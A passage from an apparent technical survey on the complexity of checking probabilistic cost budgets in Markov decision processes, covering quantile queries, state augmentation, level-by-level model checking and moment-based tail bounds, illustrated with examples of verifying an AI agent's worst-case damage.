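which is at least 1/2 exactly when $a \ge b$. This condition joins several inequalities with "and" and "or". The proof does not work for the single inequality $K \le B$.

No significant unconditional hardness result is known for PosSLP, according to *PosSLP and Sum of Squares* (2024). *On the Hardness of PosSLP* (Bürgisser and Jindal, 2023) gave the first conditional one, showing that if a certain conjecture about polynomials holds, a fast randomised algorithm for PosSLP would yield one for every problem in NP. PP-hardness is therefore stronger evidence that the probability of exceeding the budget is hard to compute. The link to PosSLP suggests that loops make it harder still, because no PP algorithm for PosSLP is known.

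### From PSPACE to the counting hierarchy

A simulated run may take a long time, but it does not need much memory. The program stores the current state and the running total, and it can stop counting once the total passes the largest number in the condition. This puts the problem in a version of PP that limits memory instead of time. Janos Simon proved in the 1970s that this class equals PSPACE. Haase and Kiefer concluded that solving the problem for a fixed policy never requires more than polynomial memory, and they asked whether the bound could be improved.

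Haase and colleagues improved it two years later by grouping runs. If two runs use the same transitions the same number of times, in whatever order, they have the same cost and the same probability. The verifier can therefore add up groups instead of individual runs:

$$\Pr(K \le B) = \sum_{p} N(p) \prod_{e} \delta_e^{\,p(e)}$$

Here $p(e)$ is the number of times a run uses transition $e$, and $\delta_e$ is the probability of that transition. The sum is over every choice of counts $p$ whose total cost is at most $B$, and $N(p)$ is the number of complete runs with those counts.

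They find $N(p)$ with the BEST theorem, a classical result from graph theory that counts the closed routes that use every edge of a graph exactly once. Its formula requires only a determinant and some factorials. The sum over $p$ can still have exponentially many terms, each with exponentially many digits. However, any single digit of such a sum, product or quotient can be computed within the counting hierarchy, so the whole problem is in the counting hierarchy for any combination of inequalities in the condition. The problem is probably not PSPACE-hard, since most theorists expect the counting hierarchy to be smaller than PSPACE, but this result does not give a fast algorithm for it.

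A specification may also limit several quantities at once, such as money spent and hours of downtime. For this case, Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey (2017), in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Chains with Multi-Dimensional Costs*, give an algorithm that approximates the probability to any desired precision, again using the BEST theorem. They also show that a yes-or-no version of the problem is in the counting hierarchy. They left open whether the exact probability is always computable, or even a fraction of two whole numbers.

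### Averages and quantiles

Expected cost takes only polynomial time to compute, but it is not an adequate substitute for the probability of exceeding a budget. Haase and colleagues show why with the example of an airport security check. Nine passengers in ten go through a standard check that takes 20 minutes. The tenth goes through an extended check, which starts with a 15-minute stage and ends with a 10-minute one. In between, the passenger may face extra screenings of 5 minutes each. The probability of a first extra screening is 0.2, as is the probability of another after each one.

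The average time is 20.6 minutes. The airport wants to promise that 99.999 per cent of passengers get through within 30 minutes. A passenger takes longer than that only after being sent to the extended check and then through at least two extra screenings. This has probability 0.1 × 0.2², or 0.4 per cent, so only 99.6 per cent of passengers get through in time. (The paper's figures of 21.3 minutes and 99.996 per cent do not follow from its probabilities.) The airport cannot judge from the average alone whether it can keep its promise, because the average would be the same if every passenger took exactly 20.6 minutes and nobody was late.

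The airport could instead ask what time limit it can promise to 99.999 per cent of passengers, which is 50 minutes. A passenger exceeds that limit only if they are sent to the extended check and then face six or more extra screenings, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2⁶, or about 6 in a million. A limit of 45 minutes would fail for about 32 passengers in a million. Finding the smallest budget that is sufficient with a given probability is called a quantile query. Ummels and Baier introduced such queries to the verification of probabilistic systems in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* (2013). A company could use one to find the amount of damage that its agent will stay below in all but one run in a million.

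A quantile query is about as hard as comparing the cost tail with a threshold. If a verifier can answer the threshold question for any budget, binary search over budgets finds the smallest one that works. The search needs a starting budget that is certainly large enough, and Haase and Kiefer provide one:

$$c_{max}\cdot\left\lceil n\left(\frac{-\ln(1-\tau)}{p_{min}^{\,n}}+1\right)\right\rceil$$

where $n$ is the number of states, $c_{max}$ is the largest cost of a step, $p_{min}$ is the smallest non-zero probability and $\tau$ is the required probability. The formula works because, from any state, the run ends within $n$ steps with probability at least $p_{min}^{\,n}$, so very long runs are very rare. For the three-state airport model it gives 690,840 minutes, which is far too high, but binary search needs only 20 questions to get from there to 50.

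### When the agent can choose

In an example from Haase and Kiefer, an agent has a budget of 5. Its first step costs 1 or 3, each with probability 1/2. For its second and last step, it can choose a fixed cost of 3 or a gamble that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability.

| Cost of first step | If it takes the fixed cost | If it gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total 4, within budget | Total 2 or 7, within budget half the time |
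| 3 | Total 6, over budget | Total 4 or 9, within budget half the time |

An agent that ignores what it has already spent keeps to the budget with probability 1/2, whether it always takes the fixed cost, always gambles, or tosses a coin to decide. The best policy takes the fixed cost after paying 1 and gambles after paying 3, and it succeeds with probability 3/4. The gamble costs 3.5 on average, so an agent that minimises expected cost always pays the fixed 3 and succeeds with probability 1/2.

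A verifier searches for the worst policy, which does the opposite. This policy gambles after incurring a cost of 1 and takes the fixed cost after incurring a cost of 3, so it exceeds the budget with probability 3/4. If the verifier considered only policies that ignore past cost, it would report a maximum probability of 1/2, which is too low.

Memory also matters when a limit must hold without exception. *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013) describes a commuter who must reach work within an hour and wants a short average journey. The car averages 33 minutes but can take more than an hour in heavy traffic. The bicycle always meets the limit and averages 45 minutes. A better plan is to try the train and go home for the bicycle after three delays in a row. This plan never takes more than 58 minutes and averages about 37, but the commuter has to count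 the delays.

A policy that depends on the running total may need a separate instruction for every possible total, and there can be exponentially many totals. Using the same action for a range of totals can shorten the policy, as in "take the fixed cost up to 2, gamble above that". *Taming Infinity one Chunk at a Time* (2025) studies how to analyse such policies for decision processes with a counter.

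### Choosing against chance without loops

The need to react to past cost makes the problem harder. Haase and Kiefer show this with a game for which deciding who can force a win is PSPACE-complete. Two players go through a list of numbers and take turns deciding whether to add the next one to a shared sum. The player who moves first wins if the final sum equals a target, and the other wins otherwise. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5, 5 and 0 and the target is 5, the first player can always win by leaving out the 3 and then adding the second 5 only if the opponent left out the first.

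As in the proof for models described by variables, the agent makes the first player's moves and coin tosses determine the second player's. The agent can therefore hit the target with probability 1 exactly when the first player can force a win. This already proves PSPACE-hardness for the condition that the total equals a given number, which combines two inequalities: the total is at least that number and at most that number.

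If the only condition is $K \le B$, the agent could meet it by adding no cost. Haase and Kiefer therefore give it a reason to add cost. After each round, the run ends with probability equal to the cost of that round divided by a huge number $M$. If it ends while the total is at most $B$, the agent succeeds. If the run lasts through every round, a final charge of $B+1$ puts the total over budget. The agent's probability of success is then roughly the total cost of its rounds divided by $M$, as long as that total does not exceed $B$, so its best plan is to make the total exactly $B$.

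The threshold has to separate an agent that can always hit $B$ from one that sometimes misses. With $n$ numbers in the list there are $n/2$ coin tosses, so each sequence of tosses has probability $2^{-n/2}$. Missing $B$ by one unit on one sequence lowers the probability of success by $2^{-n/2}/M$. Haase and Kiefer set the threshold half that amount below $B/M$, and choose $M$ large enough that the error in the rough calculation is smaller than this gap.

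Polynomial memory is also enough to solve the problem when the model has no loops. A program can try each action and outcome in turn, compute the best probability from the resulting state, and keep only the current branch in memory, which is never longer than the number of states. The problem without loops is therefore PSPACE-complete.

In *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal*, Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017) consider questions such as the largest expected cost of repairs in the cases where a particular failure occurs. As with budgets, the worst policy may need a counter, and comparing this expected cost with a threshold is PSPACE-complete in models without loops.

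### Choosing with loops

With loops, the agent can make exponentially many choices in one run. Haase and Kiefer use another two-player game, the countdown game, in which the players move along the edges of a graph. At each turn the first player names a number, the second chooses an edge labeled with that number, and the number is added to a running total. The first player wins when the total equals a target $T$. Because $T$ is written in binary, the game can last for exponentially many turns, and deciding who wins is EXP-complete.

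The agent again takes the first player's place, and random moves replace the second player's. Every policy has to reach a final state with probability 1, so each move has some probability of ending the game early and sending the agent to a finishing stage. There the agent can choose whether to add 1 to its total cost, then whether to add 2, then 4, and so on, so it can bring any total below $T$ up to exactly $T$. Ending early therefore doesn't harm an agent that was winning. If the second player had a winning strategy, the random moves follow it with positive probability, and the agent then misses $T$.

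Deciding whether some policy makes the total exactly $T$ with probability 1 is therefore EXP-complete. The same holds when an agent must earn a minimum utility without exceeding a maximum cost. If every step earns exactly as much as it costs and both limits are $T$, the agent has to hit $T$ exactly. A company faces this kind of problem when it requires its agent to complete a minimum amount of work within a budget.

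### The version that safety verification needs

So far the question has been whether *some* policy meets the condition. A verifier who does not trust the agent must check whether *every* policy stays within the budget with probability at least $\tau$, and so searches for a policy that exceeds it with probability greater than $1-\tau$.

Haase and Kiefer prove that this version is just as hard. It is PSPACE-complete without loops, even for one inequality, and EXP-complete in general. For a single inequality they have to change the proof, because the agent now wants a large total. In the changed proof, each round carries a small risk, proportional to its cost, that the run ends before the agent incurs that cost. The agent therefore does best by reaching the limit with no more cost than necessary.

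The following results are known for the two kinds of condition. When the policy is not fixed, they hold whether the question is about some policy or about every policy.

| Model | Any combination of inequalities | Only $K \le B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy, no loops | PP-complete | PP-complete |
| Fixed policy, loops | PP-hard and PosSLP-hard, in the counting hierarchy | PP-hard, in the counting hierarchy |
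| Free policy, no loops | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Free policy, loops | EXP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in EXP |

The rule "never cause more than 100,000 dollars of damage in total" is a single inequality, and a real agent can usually repeat its actions. If the agent's policy is not known, the problem belongs in the bottom right-hand cell, where the exact complexity is open. The upper bound there comes from adding the running total to the state. Haase and Kiefer explain that their PSPACE-hardness proof does not extend to EXP-hardness because, with loops, a run can have exponentially many steps. The probability of such a run can be so small that a threshold precise enough for the proof would need exponentially many digits.

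Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) nearly closed this gap in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*. In their problem, every step counts as one unit and the limit $H$ on the number of steps is written in binary. They prove that deciding whether the policy most likely to reach a given state within $H$ steps can begin with a given action is EXP-complete. Their result also settles a related question, open since 1987, about finding the best policy for a fixed number of steps.

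If the given state is a bad one, the problem concerns the worst policy for an agent with a deadline, such as one that might leak credentials before it stops after a fixed number of steps. No polynomial-time algorithm can always find that policy's first action, because P and EXP are known to differ. Value iteration can find it but needs $H$ rounds.

Finding the worst policy's first action and deciding whether its probability of success is above a threshold are different problems. Two actions may lead to probabilities so close that no threshold of reasonable length lies between them. Balaji and colleagues left open the corresponding threshold question for expected reward.

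## State augmentation and the size of numbers

An engineer can rewrite a rule about bad states as a budget without changing the model. Rewriting a budget as a rule about bad states multiplies the number of states by roughly the size of the budget, and this increase causes most of the difficulty of checking a budget.

### A bad state as a budget of zero

To turn the credentials rule into a budget, charge 1 for the step on which a run first enters a bad state, charge nothing for any other step, and set the budget to 0. The total $K$ is then 1 if the agent ever leaks the credentials and 0 if it never does, so

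$$\Pr(K > 0) = \Pr(\text{reach } F).$$

The conversion keeps the states and transitions the same, and the only new numbers are zeros and ones. *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs* (Arming, Bartocci and colleagues, 2018) gives it for a single target state. A step earns 1 if it enters the target from outside, and the target then leads only to itself, so no run can earn the 1 twice.

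Because $K$ is always 0 or 1, its average is the probability of a leak. For a bad-state rule, the expected cost therefore gives this probability directly, and it is easy to compute. If the agent could leave the bad state and incur the cost again each time it re-entered, the average would instead be the expected number of leaks.

### A budget as a bad state

The conversion in the other direction is called state augmentation, and it has four steps:

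1. Pair every state $q$ with a running total $c$. The pair $(q,c)$ means that the agent is in state $q$ and has caused damage $c$ so far. The run starts at $(q_0, 0)$.
2. Copy every transition at every total. If action $a$ in state $q$ leads to $q'$ at cost $k$ with probability $p$, then $a$ in $(q,c)$ leads to $(q', c+k)$ with probability $p$.
3. Replace all pairs whose total is above $B$ with a single state, "over", which leads only to itself.
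4. Make "over" the bad state.

Haase and Kiefer write the transition rule as

$$\delta\big((q,c),a\big)(q',c') = \Delta(q,a)(q',\,c'-c),$$

where $\Delta(q,a)(q',k)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $q$ leads to $q'$ and costs $k$.

Without the third step, the model would be infinite whenever the agent can repeat a costly action. Merging the totals above $B$ is safe because costs are never negative, so a total that has passed $B$ stays above it. If the model allowed refunds, a run could go over budget and come back under it, and a verifier checking the final total would have to keep the totals above $B$ separate.

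Until the accumulated cost exceeds the budget, each run of the original model matches one run of the augmented model with the same probability. The probability of exceeding the budget therefore equals the probability of reaching the state "over", and the linear program for bad states can compute its maximum. The worst policy in the augmented model depends only on the current augmented state, so in the original model it depends only on the current state and the running total.

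The maintenance agent with a budget of 100,000 dollars makes a small example. With 10,000 dollars as the unit, the quick step costs 4, the careful step costs 1 and the budget is 10. Let $v(c)$ be the largest probability of going over budget when the agent is still working and the total is $c$. From a total of 7 upwards, a quick step breaks the budget for certain, so $v(c) = 1$. Below that,

$$v(c) = \max\{\,0.02\,v(c+4),\; 0.499\,v(c+1)\,\}.$$

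Working down from 7 gives the whole table:

| Damage so far (thousand dollars) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability of exceeding the budget | 0.0077 | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.124 | 0.249 | 0.499 | 1 |

The careful step gives the larger value at every total below 70, so the worst policy takes seven careful steps before a quick one.

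### Counting the states

With $n$ states and a budget of $B$ units, the augmented model has up to $n(B+1)+1$ states: $n$ for each total from 0 to $B$, and one for "over". For a model with 1,000 states and a budget of one million dollars, the size depends on the unit:

| Unit | Budget in that unit | Binary digits in the budget | States in the augmented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cent | 100,000,000 | 27 | about $10^{11}$ |
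| Dollar | 1,000,000 | 20 | about $10^9$ |
| Thousand dollars | 1,000 | 10 | about $10^6$ |

A budget of 100 million cents takes 27 binary digits to write, because it lies between $2^{26}$ (about 67 million) and $2^{27}$ (about 134 million). Changing the unit from thousands of dollars to cents adds only 17 binary digits to the specification but makes the model 100,000 times larger. Current tools can solve and certify a model with a million states. A model with 100,000 times as many would have $10^{11}$ states, and storing one probability per state would take 800 gigabytes.

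Solving the augmented model takes time polynomial in $n$ and $B$. This is pseudo-polynomial time, because a budget with $d$ binary digits can be almost as large as $2^d$. Haase and Kiefer derive their general upper bound, EXP, from this construction. The augmented model is at most exponentially larger than the input, and linear programming solves it in time polynomial in its size, so the whole calculation takes at most exponential time.

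The same construction is fast if the budget is a small whole number. A limit of 20 outages a year multiplies the 1,000 states by 21, and a limit of three serious incidents multiplies them by four. The PP-hardness of budget rules doesn't contradict this, because its proof relies on costs with hundreds of digits.

The factor depends on how many units the budget contains, so a sum of money can be as easy to handle as a count. If every cost is a multiple of some number $g$, the verifier can divide the costs and the budget by $g$, rounding the budget down, without changing any answer. That is why the maintenance agent needed only 11 totals. Real invoices rarely have a large common divisor. Bills of 1,234.57 dollars and 99.99 dollars, for example, have no common unit larger than a cent, and rounding them to the nearest thousand makes the answer approximate.

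Fractional costs can lead to larger whole numbers than costs in cents. *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hahn and Hartmanns, 2016) turns fractional costs into whole numbers by multiplying the costs and the budget by the least common multiple of the denominators. If three kinds of step take 1/7, 1/11 and 1/13 of a second, the common unit is 1/1001 of a second, and a limit of one hour becomes 3,603,600 units.

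Only totals that can occur need a state. Suppose each incident causes at least 10,000 dollars of damage, so at most 100 incidents fit within a million-dollar budget. If an incident can have only three different costs, there are at most 176,851 ways to combine up to 100 of them, and therefore at most that many totals, whatever the three costs are. With ten different costs, the number of combinations exceeds $10^{13}$, and nearly every total in cents might occur.

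### Several budgets at once

A company may want to limit damage, downtime and complaints separately. The augmented state then needs a counter for each, and the sizes multiply:

$$n \times (B_1+1) \times (B_2+1) \times \cdots \times (B_d+1).$$

Suppose a model has 1,000 states and budgets of 1,000 units of damage, 100 hours of downtime and 20 complaints. Adding any one budget to the state gives at most about a million states, but adding all three gives about two billion. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of budgets, even if every budget is small enough to write in tally marks.

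If breaking any of the budgets is a catastrophe, one "over" state is still enough. A specification may instead limit the probability of breaking each budget separately, for example to one run in a thousand for damage and one in a hundred for downtime. The model must then record which budgets the run has already broken, which adds one value to each counter. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives an algorithm that decides whether a single policy can meet several such requirements. A tree of all possible histories would be doubly exponential in size, because its depth can be exponential. The algorithm merges histories that have the same state and the same totals as it builds the tree, which reduces the size to a single exponential. The remaining calculation is polynomial in the size of the merged model but exponential in the number of requirements.

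A verifier can also leave one of the quantities out of the state. In *Energy-Utility Quantiles*, Baier, Daum and colleagues (2015) ask how much energy a system needs to complete $u$ units of work with a given probability. They put only the work into the state. A step that does $w$ units of work moves the counter from $i$ to $\min\{u, i+w\}$, so all amounts of $u$ or more share one level, much as "over" stands for every total above a budget. Energy remains a cost on the steps, and they handle it one level at a time.

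### One level at a time

The probability of breaking a budget with $i$ units left depends only on the probabilities with $i$ units or fewer left. A verifier can therefore solve the model for a remaining budget of 0, then 1, then 2, up to $B$. Each problem is about as large as the original model, so the verifier never has to build the full product of states and totals. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes this method as a series of calls on the much smaller model.

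Only zero-cost steps link states within a level, since any other step leads to a level that the verifier has already solved. If the zero-cost steps form no loops, the verifier can complete the level in a single pass through the states, without solving equations. Baier and colleagues also discard a level as soon as no step from an unsolved level can lead to it, so the number of levels in memory is never much more than the largest cost of a single step.

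The level-by-level method was added to PRISM and tested on a ring of ten processes that pass tokens around at random until only one token is left. The model has 1,023 states. Reaching a single token with probability 0.99 takes 117 steps under the most favourable policy and 130 under the least favourable. Computing the 117 took 11,552 seconds (over three hours) with a single linear program over all pairs of state and budget, and 0.14 seconds with the level-by-level method. With 15 processes, the linear program had not finished after 12 hours, while the level-by-level method took about 12 seconds. Some of this gap comes from the general-purpose solver used for the large linear program.

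Hahn and Hartmanns compare the new methods more fairly, against the usual practice of adding a counter to the model. For a protocol that resends lost messages, with a limit of 630 time units, the model with the counter had 206.9 million states and took 826 seconds. Without the counter, the model had 0.4 million states and took one second, and their modified value iteration then took 17 seconds to compute the probabilities. On several other benchmarks, the model with the counter was unfinished after the 30-minute limit.

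The calculation for a budget of $B$ also produces the answer for every smaller budget. The verifier obtains the whole distribution of the total and can read off any quantile. Hahn and Hartmanns point out that this takes no more memory than tools previously needed for the average alone. Volk and colleagues use Storm this way to plot the chance of winning their board game within each number of rounds from 0 to 40.

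With several budgets, the levels form a grid instead of a line. *Multi-cost Bounded Tradeoff Analysis in MDP* (2020) extends both the method and quantiles to this case. A quantile for two budgets is a set of pairs, because a company that allows more hours may be able to allow less money. In tests with Storm, runs that finished within two hours used up to 36 gigabytes of memory with the full product and up to 5 gigabytes with the level-by-level method. The full product was sometimes faster for small budgets, because it contains only the combinations of state and level that can occur, while the level-by-level method solves every level for every state.

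These methods save memory but don't reduce the number of levels. For the 1,000-state model with a budget in cents, the verifier must still compute $10^{11}$ values, which takes about 17 minutes at 100 million a second. If the most damaging step costs 10,000 dollars, the verifier must keep a million levels in about 8 gigabytes of memory. A good desktop computer can manage both. For a model of an agent's permissions with a million states, the same budget would take 12 days and 8 terabytes. Hahn and Hartmanns's algorithms do not store old levels, but they accept only costs of 0 and 1. A step that costs $r$ becomes a chain of $r$ steps that cost 1 each, so large costs use up memory too.

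Errors also add up from level to level. To guarantee that the final probability is accurate to within one in a million after 100 million levels, the verifier should solve each level to within about $10^{-14}$, close to the limit of ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

### Deadlines

If an algorithm could skip most of the levels, large budgets would no longer be a problem. The simplest case to try is when every step costs 1, so the total cost is the number of steps and the budget is a deadline $H$. For example, a verifier might ask how likely the agent is to leak the credentials within its first billion steps. Solving this level by level is ordinary value iteration with $H$ rounds.

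When the policy is fixed, a verifier can compute probabilities many steps ahead without working through every step. Squaring the matrix of one-step probabilities gives the two-step probabilities, squaring the result gives the four-step probabilities, and thirty squarings cover more than a billion steps. The exact probabilities can have an enormous number of digits, but a verifier who accepts rounding can keep them short.

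When the agent can choose, the best action may depend on how much time is left, so there is no single transition table to square. This difficulty underlies Balaji and colleagues' result that deciding whether a given action is a best first move is EXP-complete when $H$ is written in binary. If $H$ is at most polynomial in the size of the model, $H$ rounds of value iteration solve the problem in polynomial time.

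The proof makes value iteration carry out an arbitrary computation. It starts from a variant in which the agent has to be in the target state after exactly $H$ steps. Suppose there are two states, $s$ and $t$, where the agent starts in $s$ and the target is $t$. From $s$, a safe move always leads to $t$, and a gamble leads to $s$ or $t$ with equal probability. From $t$, the agent always returns to $s$. If $H$ is odd, the agent should start with the safe move, because alternating between the states puts it in $t$ at the end. If $H$ is even, alternating would leave it in $s$, so it should gamble in the hope of staying in $s$ for one step. The best first move therefore changes every time $H$ grows by one.

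Multiplying the probabilities after $n$ rounds by $2^n$ turns them into whole numbers, $x$ for state $s$ and $y$ for state $t$. They start at 0 and 1, and each round replaces them, both at once, with

$$x \leftarrow \max(x+y,\; 2y), \qquad y \leftarrow 2x.$$

Value iteration on this model is a small program that repeats additions and a maximum $H$ times. Balaji and colleagues show that with more states, such programs can simulate a computer whose memory is stored in the digits of the numbers. After exponentially many rounds, the numbers can have exponentially many digits, which is enough memory for any computation in EXP. A further construction changes the condition from "after exactly $H$ steps" to "within $H$ steps".

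None of this can happen without a deadline, because one fixed action per state is then optimal. When there is a deadline of $H$ steps, the best action can also depend on how many steps are left, so being in a state with 500 steps left is a different situation from being in it with 499 left. With $n$ states, there are $nH$ such situations. Requiring certainty also makes the problem easier, since deciding whether the agent can reach the target within $H$ steps with probability 1 takes only polynomial time.

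Allowing a small error reduces the memory a policy needs. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen (2012) prove in *Strategy complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision processes and simple stochastic games* that a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best needs at most $\log\log(1/\epsilon) + n + 1$ memory states, where $n$ is the number of states in the model, whatever the deadline. For a model with 1,000 states and an error of one in a million, the bound is about 1,005 memory states. The theorem does not limit the time it takes to find such a policy.

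Hahn and Hartmanns also consider models in which time is continuous and cost builds up at a rate that depends on the state, as a cloud-computing bill grows faster while more servers are running. Checking a limit on such a cost is undecidable in general, though it remains decidable if the limit is on elapsed time.

### Is the contrast only a matter of notation?

A sceptic could say that the comparison is unfair because the two definitions are equally hard to check and only the notation differs. The polynomial bound for bad states is relative to the length of a list with one entry per state, which is a kind of tally, while budgets are written in binary. Checking a budget also takes polynomial time if the budget is written in tally marks, and checking a bad-state rule is EXP-complete if a short program describes the states.

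Adding a 27-bit counter to a model adds 27 yes-or-no variables, so the augmented model has a short description and a great many states. If the verifier already describes the states by variables, finding the largest probability of catastrophe stays within EXP when a budget is added. The company also chooses the unit of cost, and few companies need to know to the cent whether an agent has caused a million dollars of damage.

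However, writing numbers in binary does not by itself make a problem hard. Haase and Kiefer note that finding the shortest route through a network and minimising expected cost both take polynomial time even when the numbers are in binary. Even the damage rule is easy to check if the company demands certainty. *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* gives polynomial-time algorithms for probability thresholds of 0 and 1, so a verifier can quickly check whether an agent can ever cause more than a million dollars of damage, even with every cost in cents. Roughly, the verifier only has to find the most expensive route. This check is of little use for an agent that might always have to repeat a costly step, because no finite budget is certain to be enough. The company then has to settle for a threshold such as one in a million, which makes the problem hard again.

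Balaji and colleagues address the objection for deadlines. A deadline $H$ written in binary is a short description of an exponentially long model, but each of the model's $H$ layers has only $n$ states. The usual proofs that short descriptions make a problem harder need a structure that is also exponentially wide, to hold the memory of the machine they simulate. Those proofs do not work here, so Balaji and colleagues had to put the memory in the digits of the probabilities. Binary notation also cannot explain why choice matters so much, since the problem with a binary deadline and a fixed policy can be solved with polynomial memory.

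Marking some states as bad adds no work to a model that an engineer has already built, while a budget multiplies the number of values to compute by up to $B+1$. The engineer can keep that factor small by limiting the number of incidents instead of the total damage. A rule that allows at most three incidents above 100,000 dollars multiplies the states by four, while a limit on total damage in cents may multiply them by 100 million. But the two limits forbid different behaviour. An agent that causes a hundred outages of 99,000 dollars each does 9.9 million dollars of damage without breaking the limit on incidents.

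## Variance, expected cost and other summaries of the total

A verifier who cannot compute the whole distribution of the accumulated cost can try to compute a summary instead, such as the average, the variance or the largest single-step cost. Some of these summaries can be computed in polynomial time, even when every cost is written in binary, and a few give a guaranteed upper bound on the cost tail. Others are as hard to compute as the tail itself.

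### Two sets of linear equations

Suppose the policy is fixed. Let $m_s$ be the average cost still to come from state $s$, and let $q_s$ be the average of its square, also called the second moment. If the step from $s$ costs $c_s$ and leads to $t$, the cost still to come is $c_s + K_t$, where $K_t$ is the cost still to come from $t$. Its square is $c_s^2 + 2c_sK_t + K_t^2$. Averaging over the next state gives

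$$m_s = c_s + \sum_t \delta(s)(t)\, m_t$$
$$q_s = c_s^2 + 2c_s\sum_t \delta(s)(t)\, m_t + \sum_t \delta(s)(t)\, q_t$$

with both values 0 once the run is over. The variance is $q_s - m_s^2$. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013), in *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*, adapt these equations from work by Sobel in 1982 and show that they have exactly one solution if the run can end from every state.

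In units of 10,000 dollars, the equations for the maintenance agent that always takes the careful step are $m = 1 + 0.499m$ and $q = 1 + 2 \times 0.499m + 0.499q$. They give $m = 1.996$, $q = 5.972$ and a variance of 1.988. The agent causes about 20,000 dollars of damage on average, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 14,100 dollars.

A model with $n$ states gives $n$ linear equations for the averages and, once those are solved, $n$ more for the second moments. The costs appear only as coefficients, so adding a digit to every cost makes the arithmetic slightly longer but adds no equations. In the augmented model, the extra digit multiplies the number of unknowns by ten. Third and higher moments work the same way as the second, each with its own set of linear equations.

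### From moments to a bound on the tail

Markov's inequality turns an average into a bound on the tail. Runs that cost at least $d$ contribute at least $d \cdot \Pr(K \ge d)$ to the average $m$, so

$$\Pr(K \ge d) \le \frac{m}{d}.$$

Cantelli's inequality also uses the variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Pr(K \ge m+t) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+t^2}.$$

To prove it, take any $u \ge 0$. The square $(K-m+u)^2$ is at least $(t+u)^2$ whenever $K \ge m+t$, and its expected value is $\sigma^2+u^2$. Markov's inequality therefore bounds the probability that $K \ge m+t$ by $(\sigma^2+u^2)/(t+u)^2$, which is smallest at $u = \sigma^2/t$.

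The agent that orders four parts, each in stock with probability 1/2, spends 10.5 thousand dollars on average, with a variance of 29.75. The bounds on its chance of spending 18 thousand or more are:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Markov, on the total | 10.5 / 18 | 0.58 |
| Markov, on its square | 140 / 18² | 0.43 |
| Cantelli | 29.75 / (29.75 + 7.5²) | 0.35 |
| Markov, on its fourth power | 33,939.5 / 18⁴ | 0.32 |
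| Exact value | 2 / 16 | 0.125 |

*Central Moment Analysis for Cost Accumulators in Probabilistic Programs* (Wang, Hoffmann and Reps, 2020) derives such bounds automatically for programs with loops and recursion. One of its examples is a random walk that moves forward half a unit per step on average and has to cover a distance $d$, which takes at most $2d+4$ steps on average. When $d$ is large, the average gives an upper bound of about 1/2 on the probability of needing $4d$ steps or more, and the second moment gives about 1/4. The variance gives a bound that falls towards 0 as $d$ grows, because the variance grows in proportion to $d$ while the square of the gap between $2d$ and $4d$ grows in proportion to $d^2$.

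No formula that uses only the mean and variance can give a tighter bound than Cantelli's. An agent that spends 18,000 dollars with probability 0.346 and 6,533 dollars otherwise has the same mean and variance as the purchasing agent and reaches the bound exactly. An agent that spends 3,000 dollars with probability 0.346 and 14,467 dollars otherwise has the same mean and variance too, but it never spends 18,000. More moments would distinguish these agents, but a verifier needs up to 15 moments to be sure of the exact distribution over 16 possible totals, and the number of possible totals can be exponential.

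These bounds are weakest for rare events. Suppose a company wants a budget that the careful maintenance agent exceeds in at most one run in a million. The smallest such budget is 200,000 dollars, since 0.499²⁰ is just under one in a million. Cantelli's inequality guarantees this rate only for budgets at least about 1,000 standard deviations above the mean, or 14 million dollars, and Markov's inequality only for budgets of at least 20 billion dollars.

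### An average that works for rare events

Applying Markov's inequality to $z^K$, for some number $z$ above 1, often gives a much better bound on a distant tail:

$$\Pr(K \ge d) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[z^K]}{z^d}.$$

This average is easy to handle because $z^{c+K_t} = z^c \cdot z^{K_t}$. The cost so far only multiplies the average by $z^c$, so it doesn't affect which action makes the average largest. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, list the exponential as one of the few cases in which the agent doesn't need a running total.

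A verifier can therefore cover every policy with one number $h_s$ per state. Set $h_s$ to 1 where the run is over, and elsewhere require

$$h_s \ge \sum_t \delta(s,a)(t)\, z^{c(s,a)}\, h_t \quad\text{for every available action } a.$$

By the same induction as for bad states, $h_s$ is then at least the average of $z^K$ under any policy. For the maintenance agent, $z = 1.89$ and $h = 16.8$ will do:

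- Careful step: 1.89 × (0.501 + 0.499 × 16.8) = 16.79, which is at most 16.8.
- Quick step: 1.89⁴ × (0.98 + 0.02 × 16.8) = 16.79, which is at most 16.8.

Exceeding the budget of 100,000 dollars means reaching at least 11 units. Under any policy, the probability of this is at most 16.8/1.89¹¹, or 0.0153. The exact maximum is 0.0077. For the careful agent and a threshold of one in a million, the best $z$ gives a budget of 250,000 dollars, close to the true value of 200,000 dollars.

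The verifier has to choose $z$ well. For the careful agent, the average is infinite if $z$ is about 2.004 or more. For the four purchases, where 18,000 dollars is not far above the mean, even the best $z$ gives a bound of about 0.34, which is hardly better than Cantelli's. The method also can't show that an agent is unsafe, because a bound above the threshold may be too loose.

### Limits on expected cost

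When the agent can choose its actions, a company may want the most useful policy whose expected cost stays below a limit $C$. A model with such a limit is called a constrained MDP, and linear programming solves it. The unknowns are the frequencies $x(s,a)$, where $x(s,a)$ is the average number of times per run that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The average number of visits to each state must equal the average number of arrivals:

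$$\sum_a x(s,a) = [s = s_0] + \sum_{t,b} \delta(t,b)(s)\, x(t,b), \qquad x(s,a) \ge 0,$$

where $[s = s_0]$ is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others. The limit on expected cost is one more linear constraint:

$$\sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\, x(s,a) \le C.$$

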